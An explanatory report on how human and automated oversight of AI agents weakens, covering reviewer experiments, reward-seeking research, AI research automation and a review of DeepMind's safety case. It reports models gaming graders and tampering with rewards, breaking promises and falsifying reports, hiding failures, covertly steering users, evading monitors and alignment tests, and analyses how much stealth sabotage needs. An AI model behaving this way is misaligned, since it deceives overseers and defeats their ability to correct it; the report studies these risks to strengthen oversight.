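Watching for something that rarely happens is difficult even for a skilled and motivated person. Bainbridge cited research showing that people lose effective attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer is therefore likely to miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes when the agent makes fewer of them, although the total number missed may still fall.

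Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on how well people review a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants with at least basic Python skills completed six small programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a flaw that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the flaw was silent, so the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

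Participants fixed the silent flaw in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners caught 17% of the flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

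A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent flaws in tasks that came right after one that had failed its checks. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its direction fits several interviewees' accounts that an obvious error prompts them to check properly.

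The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of inattention, lack of skill and trust in the agent. Its participants were aged 19 to 35 and worked on short tasks in a laboratory. A professional who has looked after the same code for years might do better, but would also have to keep up the effort through months of mostly correct work from the agent, which no short experiment can reproduce.

Supervising an agent can help people even when it narrows their attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent that operated websites for them, some of which used manipulative designs such as hidden information. The supervisors avoided more of these traps than people who did the tasks alone, but they focused on the path the agent had chosen, reported a heavier mental load and noticed fewer of the manipulative designs. Such supervisors may catch an agent's wrong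 steps but miss harms that don't appear in its plan.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence shows it is wrong. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people is a small sample, but the result makes sense because the most skilled readers had the most accuracy to lose by letting the software guide their search.

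AI advice can also stop people from recognising what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). These figures show that people seldom noticed when they should have held back, but not that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the advice was always wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but they still declined to answer far less often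 than people without AI.

The advice in these experiments was simply mistaken. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested AI advisers, some of which had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises their study. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an adviser. The advisers with secret instructions raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, yet more than three quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. The decisions were hypothetical and the participants were not experts, so the study doesn't show whether professionals would be harder to steer on professional questions.

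### The 86% trial

Companies usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves, as Anthropic notes in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst spent about an hour using Anthropic's coding agent to work out whether an advisory service had made farms more productive, then recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end the service.

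The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, the analyst could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, could not alter the data, and had to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. The analysts did not know about the coin toss, and none of them guessed. In 86% of the choices, they picked the option their agent favoured.

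A coin toss decided which option each analyst's agent leaned towards. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent leaned towards it than when their agent leaned towards the other. If the agents had made no difference, the analysts' choices would have matched the coin toss about half the time. Because the agents were assigned by chance, this is strong evidence that they caused the difference.

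新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 11 of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited chose to do the task without AI. This group was therefore not a randomised control. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes against 65. The 55% is presumably only six people, and analysts who decline to use AI may differ from those who accept it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the agent was useful and that relying on it was often sensible.

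Either option was defensible, so the trial measured how the agent influenced analysts rather than whether they made mistakes. The danger is that an analyst's agreement added no independent judgement, while anyone who read the report would assume that it had. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect.

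Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar effect without AI, in an experiment where experienced estate agents and students valued properties after seeing a manipulated asking price. The price swayed the professionals as much as the students, but the students admitted this and the professionals mostly denied it. An organisation therefore cannot find out how much its reviewers defer just by asking them.

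The agents' effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Which option they favoured on that question shifted the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, 82% of the decisions to expand or end the service could be predicted from the options the agents had favoured on the four earlier choices alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common decision. This suggests that an agent could change a conclusion by influencing the steps before it, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

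The trial has several limitations. The researchers told the agent to take a side, used a single task with artificial data, and recruited people who knew the statistical methods but not farming. They registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. An agent with no assigned side may argue less one-sidedly, but it still has preferences. KIberblick reports that such an agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many teams use the same model, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Reviewers who use an AI model to judge whether its successor is safe could make the same mistake.

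### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these processes into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person working with an agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and anticipating harm, and they get so many requests that they soon approve them by reflex. Developers learn to save time by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes the tests. With each shortcut, they miss a chance to look for evidence or consider an alternative, so they have less practice in judgement when the next request arrives.

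This position paper draws on research from several fields but does not follow any group of overseers over time. The separate processes are better supported than the claim that supervision itself steadily weakens the people doing it. The colonoscopy study comes closest to testing that claim directly, but its doctors were using an AI aid, not supervising an agent.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives this reply some support, since participants who often used agents were no better at catching silent flaws. But it also suggests that people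 can learn, because participants caught 28% of the silent flaws in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. People who use agents in ordinary work rarely get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools, such as those that give clearer explanations and fuller logs, would solve only part of the problem. Several of their own proposals are tools, but they argue that an explanation helps only a reader who still has the skill and attention to question it, and that a fluent but wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. No interface can make up for a manager who assigns a reviewer without the necessary expertise or expects eight hours of continuous approvals. This argument is convincing for explanations but weaker for tools that need no human attention, such as a program that checks every change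 against a fixed rule, although somebody still has to choose the rule.

Users' satisfaction is poor evidence that oversight is working. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common serious problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more approval than average. Most of the concerning conversations were about personal matters such as relationships and health, and the study measured potential rather than actual harm. Even so, people may like interactions in which they have stopped judging for themselves, which is a problem for developers who train agents on users'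 approval.

There is little evidence on how often workers lose the ability to oversee agents. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, GPT-4o mini, descriptions of 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked it to imagine up to five risks for each. Of the 8,356 risks in their collection, 17.0% describe workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what an agent produces. This figure is a share of imagined scenarios, not of recorded incidents. The researchers also gave the model a framework of possible problems to consider. The framework in the paper includes over-reliance, which may have increased the number of such scenarios.

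The 17.0% is therefore a share of a model's suggestions, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that it does not estimate how often the problem occurs in real workplaces. The scenarios still have some value as a list of possibilities. Forty-five workers read scenarios about their own occupations and rated them 4.03 out of five for plausibility. In 97% of the scenarios about eroded abilities, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. This fits the experiments, in which a person was always present and formally in charge.

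### How organisations can keep reviewers capable

Regular practice without AI is the most direct protection against fading skills. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. The study of pilots suggests that such practice should include the thinking as well as handling the controls. An engineer, for example, could diagnose a real fault without an agent once a week. New recruits would need much more practice, since they have to build a skill before they can maintain it. The colonoscopy and programming studies show why practice might be necessary, but neither tested how much would be enough. Practice also takes time, so a company under pressure to release its next product will be tempted to cut it first.

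Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's makes it harder for them to defer without noticing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, with 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a developer that follows its users' preferences is unlikely to adopt them. The 86% trial also suggests that forming a judgement first offers limited protection, since most analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. If they had written down their first judgement, a colleague could at least have seen the change and questioned it.

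A reviewer cannot write an independent version of every change an agent makes, because that would cancel the benefit of having the agent. The method suits a small number of important choices, such as what a safety test should measure or what result would count as a failure. A company could also ask the agent to make the best case for each option, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest.

Rotation and breaks are meant to keep reviewers attentive. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and sharing long reviews among several people. Research on vigilance supports limiting the length of a session, but most of it involved simpler tasks than code review. Rotation can also do harm if it repeatedly sends people to systems they do not know. A tired specialist may catch a flaw that a rested reviewer new to the system would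 not recognise, so a company would do better to rotate people among tasks they understand.

Organizations can test whether reviewers are still checking an AI agent's work by planting errors in it. Airport security has tested screeners this way for years. Software inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A software company that plants flaws in an agent's code changes would have to remove any that reviewers miss before the code goes into use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed flaw should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

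If a company plants 50 flaws and its reviewers find 30, they are catching about 60% of such flaws, give or take roughly 14 percentage points. This estimate is much more informative than a record of uneventful releases. Planted errors may also improve attention by making flaws less rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people find targets when targets became rare again. Participants in the coding experiment also improved between rounds, but the experiment had no group without feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement.

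The result applies only to flaws like the ones the company planted. Reviewers might find 90% of ordinary programming mistakes and still miss a change that a misaligned agent had designed to look harmless. The company should therefore plant some flaws that imitate deliberate sabotage, and change them often enough that neither reviewers nor agents learn to recognise them.

Companies can also look for warning signs in how people review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Activity alone is a bad measure, and rewarding it would discourage careful review. In the coding experiment, participants who caught a silent flaw spent 62% of their time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. Those who missed it spent 43% of their time not typing.

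Such monitoring is also surveillance of employees. If managers use the results to decide pay or dismissals, reviewers have a reason to look for planted flaws and neglect everything else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful review, removing targets for how much work reviewers approve, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit when the work is approved.

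## How weak oversight lets misalignment persist and grow

If a reviewer approves flawed work and the developer trains the agent on that approval, the agent becomes more likely to produce similar flaws. Weak oversight can also affect later models, because a company that fails to notice a misaligned agent may let it help build and test its successor. There is good evidence that training can teach models to please whoever scores them, but the idea that misalignment grows from one generation of models to the next is still a hypothesis.

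### When approval becomes the training signal

Suppose an agent can solve a difficult task honestly 60% of the time, and can always produce a fake solution that looks finished. Its developer trains it to do more of whatever reviewers approve. If the reviewers catch 70% of the fakes, faking wins approval 30% of the time, less often than honest work, so training discourages it. If they grow tired and catch only 30%, faking wins approval 70% of the time, and the same training encourages it even though nobody decided to reward cheating.

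In this example, the incentive favors faking once reviewers catch fewer than 40% of the fakes. On a harder task, which the agent can solve honestly only 20% of the time, reviewers would have to catch more than 80% to prevent this. They therefore need to catch the largest share of fakes on the hardest tasks, where they are also most likely to lack the skill to judge the work.

The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose adds a step in which the newly trained agent makes its reviewers even less careful. Some links in this loop have much better support than others. Experiments have shown that people often accept plausible work without checking it properly, at least in short sessions. Developers also normally treat approval as success. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete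 and how often users object. This evidence does not show that any developer has trained an agent on approvals that overloaded reviewers gave without reading the work.

There is more direct evidence that training on approval produces systems that please the approver, such as the model that learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots validated users more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots.

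The evidence is weakest for the last step in the loop, in which the agent's new style makes the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation could test this by tracking whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue.

An agent that learned which mistakes its reviewer overlooks could do more damage than one that only wrote persuasively, because it could choose plans and explanations that confined its problems to things the reviewer would not inspect. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or by using a source other than the one they were supposed to use.

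This loop may matter less now that developers rely less on human approval. In much of today's reinforcement learning, the work is scored by a grader, which is a program or another AI model whose scoring isn't affected by fatigue. But people still have to design the grader and notice when a model has found a way around it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A company whose engineers no longer examine its graders can therefore end up with the same problem as one whose reviewers no longer read the model's work.

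### Testing whether models follow the grader

A model that aims to satisfy its grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour.

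The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, that described fictional preferences. In one set, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. In another set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy tended to use the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was favouring the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

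The two preferences had to conflict because, in preliminary experiments, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that other parties wanted it too. A model might then follow the grader's preference to please its users. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model can recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants.

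Researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed to increase its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.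 The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they indicated that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap also widened in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

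The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its word 91% of the time. A company with accurate, well-maintained graders might never notice the difference between this model and an honest one. If the company let its graders deteriorate, the model could start behaving worse.

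Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, another open model, from 2 points to 15.

These results do not show how a finished product behaves, since developers normally add safety training before release. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a training course project that tested only one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

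Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. This is weaker evidence than the o3 experiment provides, because a model can detect that it is being graded and still do what its developers intended.

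### Why a bad habit spreads during training

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the effect on a particular behaviour with a formula inspired by population genetics:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's weight, which determines how likely the behaviour is, and π is the share of attempts in which it appears. Ā is the behaviour's advantage, the average number of standard deviations by which those attempts beat the others in their group, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts and scores two standard deviations above average gains as much weight as a habit that appears in 20% and scores a tenth of a standard deviation above.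 Beam's developers found they could predict changes during training more accurately if they considered a behaviour's advantage as well as how common it was beforehand.

Oversight changes Ā. If a reviewer or grader catches a trick, the attempts that use it score below average and the trick becomes rarer. If nobody catches it, the trick becomes more common, and training reinforces it more strongly as it spreads, until most attempts use it.

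A trait can also spread even when the reward does not target it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. The equation implies that selection makes a trait more common if individuals with it tend to be more successful, whatever the reason. Suppose an agent's most thorough solutions tend to come with its most confident summaries. Rewarding thoroughness would then make the summaries more confident, and reviewers might find them harder to doubt.

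Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward, has an advantage over narrower tricks because it can help in nearly every task. Learning to skip a particular test, for example, helps only in tasks that contain that test. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. Adding variety is a standard way to stop a model from learning a narrow trick, but if real models behave like the toy model, it could also encourage reward-seeking.

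Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them using measurements.

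Punishing the cheating that a monitor detects can also backfire. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and a company could easily conclude that the model has improved. Hu, Ward and colleagues propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and removing those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors had missed.

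Good behaviour could spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations, to test whether the benefits would extend beyond those used in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so its effects depend heavily on how carefully people choose what to reward and check what they are actually rewarding.

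### Handing AI development over to agents

Pistillo and colleagues, also of Apollo Research, divide the handoff of AI development to AI agents into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Competition pushes companies to hand over all three, and the pressure to drop human review grows as agents speed up the work. Suppose a round of research takes nine days of work and one day of human review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If agents cut the work to one day, review takes up half of the remaining two days, and skipping it would double the company's speed. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

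Agents already do much of Anthropic's AI research and development, which the company rates on a scale of automation from zero to five. At level three, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level four, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. More than 90% of the company's AI research and development is at level three or above. Claude led 26% of it in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues take these figures from *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute.

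The rise to 26% is fast, but it does not show that agents are increasingly taking over decisions about safety and deployment, as Pistillo and colleagues infer. When AI leads a task, people by definition still approve the results, and Anthropic states that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured. But an average can hide individual lines of research in which agents lead every task, so Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report these separately.

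Review is much more automated. Automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of agent activity, according to the same Anthropic Institute report. They flag about 100,000 records a week on the platform that Anthropic measured, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million records. Staff read roughly 50 of the flagged records, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*. That is about one in 2,000 flagged records, and no more than about one in a million of all records.

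AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records before anyone reads them, so the 50 are not a random sample. If the filters reliably pick out the most serious cases, 50 could be enough. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human reviews.

To show how an incident could overwhelm human reviewers, Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them all. The review would probably go faster in an emergency, because 50 a week is the normal rate and the company could assign more people. Twenty people who each read ten flags a day would finish in 25 working days. Many of the flags might describe the same behaviour, so a sample could be enough to understand it, and the company could stop the agents before it read any flags. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could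 speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt whether this would be enough in a severe incident.

However, staff would first have to recognise the emergency. The monitors already produce about 100,000 flags in a normal week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. Staff would depend on the AI filters to tell these flags apart from the usual ones, and the filters may share the agents' blind spots.

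People still control most decisions, including whether to release a model. But in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but not which decisions. Such a rule would help only if approvers form their own judgement, which most of the analysts in the 86% trial did not do. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies send approvers deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject.

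### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a misaligned agent taking part in this work unnoticed. It could sabotage safety tests, poison its successor's training data, or slow research into detecting misalignment. The "misalignment cycle", in which each generation passes its flaws to a more capable one, is a hypothesis, and Pistillo and colleagues give no example of a completed cycle.

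The cycle can begin only if a misaligned agent escapes detection. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's production models.

The agent would also need a reason to corrupt its successor, and many misaligned agents might not have one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies of it generally do not share a goal. Such an agent would gain nothing from a misaligned successor unless producing one raised its own score. It could still do harm by submitting incomplete safety research if reviewers mistook it for finished work. Redwood Research considers reward-seekers more likely than agents that scheme towards a long-term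 goal. It also considers them easier to defend against at first, but still very dangerous if they became far more capable than people.

Misalignment could also pass to a successor without any agent intending it, because developers often train new models on text written by other models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model. Two, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test, came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples from the training data did not remove these traits, but replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different teacher did. The researchers still do not know what in the data carries the traits.

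Their work shows that filtering may not stop a model from inheriting bad behaviour. But it covers only one generation, and none of the three traits amounted to a plan to gain power. Engels and Nanda also note that a desired behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has it, so inheritance could also help preserve good alignment.

Misalignment would grow over several generations only if each model inherited or added more of it than developers removed. If engineers could count a model's dangerous tendencies and removed a fifth of them in each generation, with no new ones appearing, about a third would remain after five generations. If the number instead grew by a fifth each generation, there would be about two and a half times as many as at the start. Nobody can measure misalignment this precisely, but the example shows how a modest loss of oversight could cause misalignment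 to grow when it would otherwise have shrunk.

### What could keep agents in check

Handing review to AI does not always weaken oversight. AI monitors can examine tens of millions of records a week, which no human team could, so a company that replaced them with human reviewers would see far less of what its agents did. The monitors can also react quickly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The company took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so human action accounted for most of the delay.

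Well-aligned agents could also strengthen oversight by searching graders for loopholes, testing new models and showing reviewers where to look. A company that made good use of them might understand its next model better than its current one. But it would need to know that those agents were well aligned, and it could not rely entirely on the agents' own reports.

Planted flaws would provide some independent evidence. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole system by measuring how many of these flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related check on training, in which developers compare reviewers' approvals with independent measures of quality before using the approvals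 as a reward.

Companies may have less and less time for such checks. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and the AI systems it uses internally are probably contributing. This does not mean that AI alone doubled the pace, or that progress is equally fast on work that is harder to measure. But if models improve twice as fast and safety testing takes as long as before, a model's successor will be further ahead by the time the tests are finished.

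METR's assessment was also a limited check on Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the published version. A planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was also dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. They want the US government to set a reporting standard covering how many planted flaws go undetected, how long staff take to act on alarms and which decisions each company reserves for people.

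## How weak institutions lower the bar for a misaligned agent

How capable an undetected misaligned agent must be to do severe harm depends on the organisation around it. Suppose a company scores its model's ability to hide what it is doing at 40 out of 100. Two attentive engineers who understand the code review changes, and a model would need a score of about 80 to get a harmful one past them. A year later, one tired engineer approves changes after reading a summary, and a score of 35 would be enough. The company tests the same model again, gets 40 again and concludes that nothing has changed, although the model could now get a harmful change approved.

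No real test gives such a tidy number. But Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025, and its conclusion depended on how well the company's staff would oversee the model.

### DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear energy keep their safety cases up to date for as long as the systems operate. AI developers have borrowed the idea, and Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit example in May 2025.

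Their safety case covered the company's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad, rather than trying to prove that its goals were good, which is harder. They considered three ways it might try to cause such harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and misleading decision-makers.

The argument relies on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Phuong and colleagues claimed that a misaligned model would need both to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. If H stands for severe harm, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness, the argument runs:

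H requires both S and A.

Gemini lacks S, or it lacks A.

Therefore Gemini cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if the first line is true. But if a model could cause severe harm with only one of the abilities, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacked both. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the safety case, think one might be enough. A model unaware of its situation could do harm if its users supplied the information it needed, and one without stealth could act openly if it had persuaded staff to go along with its plan.

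Phuong and colleagues judged that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to sabotage or take over DeepMind. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from doing so, and that a model would face similar oversight. The threshold therefore depends on how well DeepMind oversees its models. If staff check a model less carefully than they check one another, a less stealthy model could do the same damage. Gemini's low scores would then be less reassuring, even if they were accurate.

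DeepMind's researchers recognised much of this. They noted that a model works faster than people, has more opportunities to do harm and may write code that its reviewers cannot follow. Commercial incentives might also lead a developer to oversee models less strictly than it oversees staff, and models might produce more code than people could properly review. The researchers still expected their argument to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors over the following four months.

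### The external review

Stephen Barrett and five colleagues, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, published their review in April 2026. The group had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and testing AI models, though some had not worked on a safety case before. One of the six, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Reviewers who follow it search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. They treat the case as incomplete until its authors have answered each defeater or justified accepting the remaining risk.

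Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. Two of them later checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The whole team tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

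DeepMind had not specified how bad "severe harm" had to be, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind had also not described the system it considered safe, so the reviewers drew up a plausible version with eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the person who approves the result, the rules on access, the monitors and the model's memory. DeepMind had tested mainly one of these components, the language model. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal" use meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

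DeepMind's tests were also narrow. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that another two counted weakly against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

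### Precursor and harm pathways

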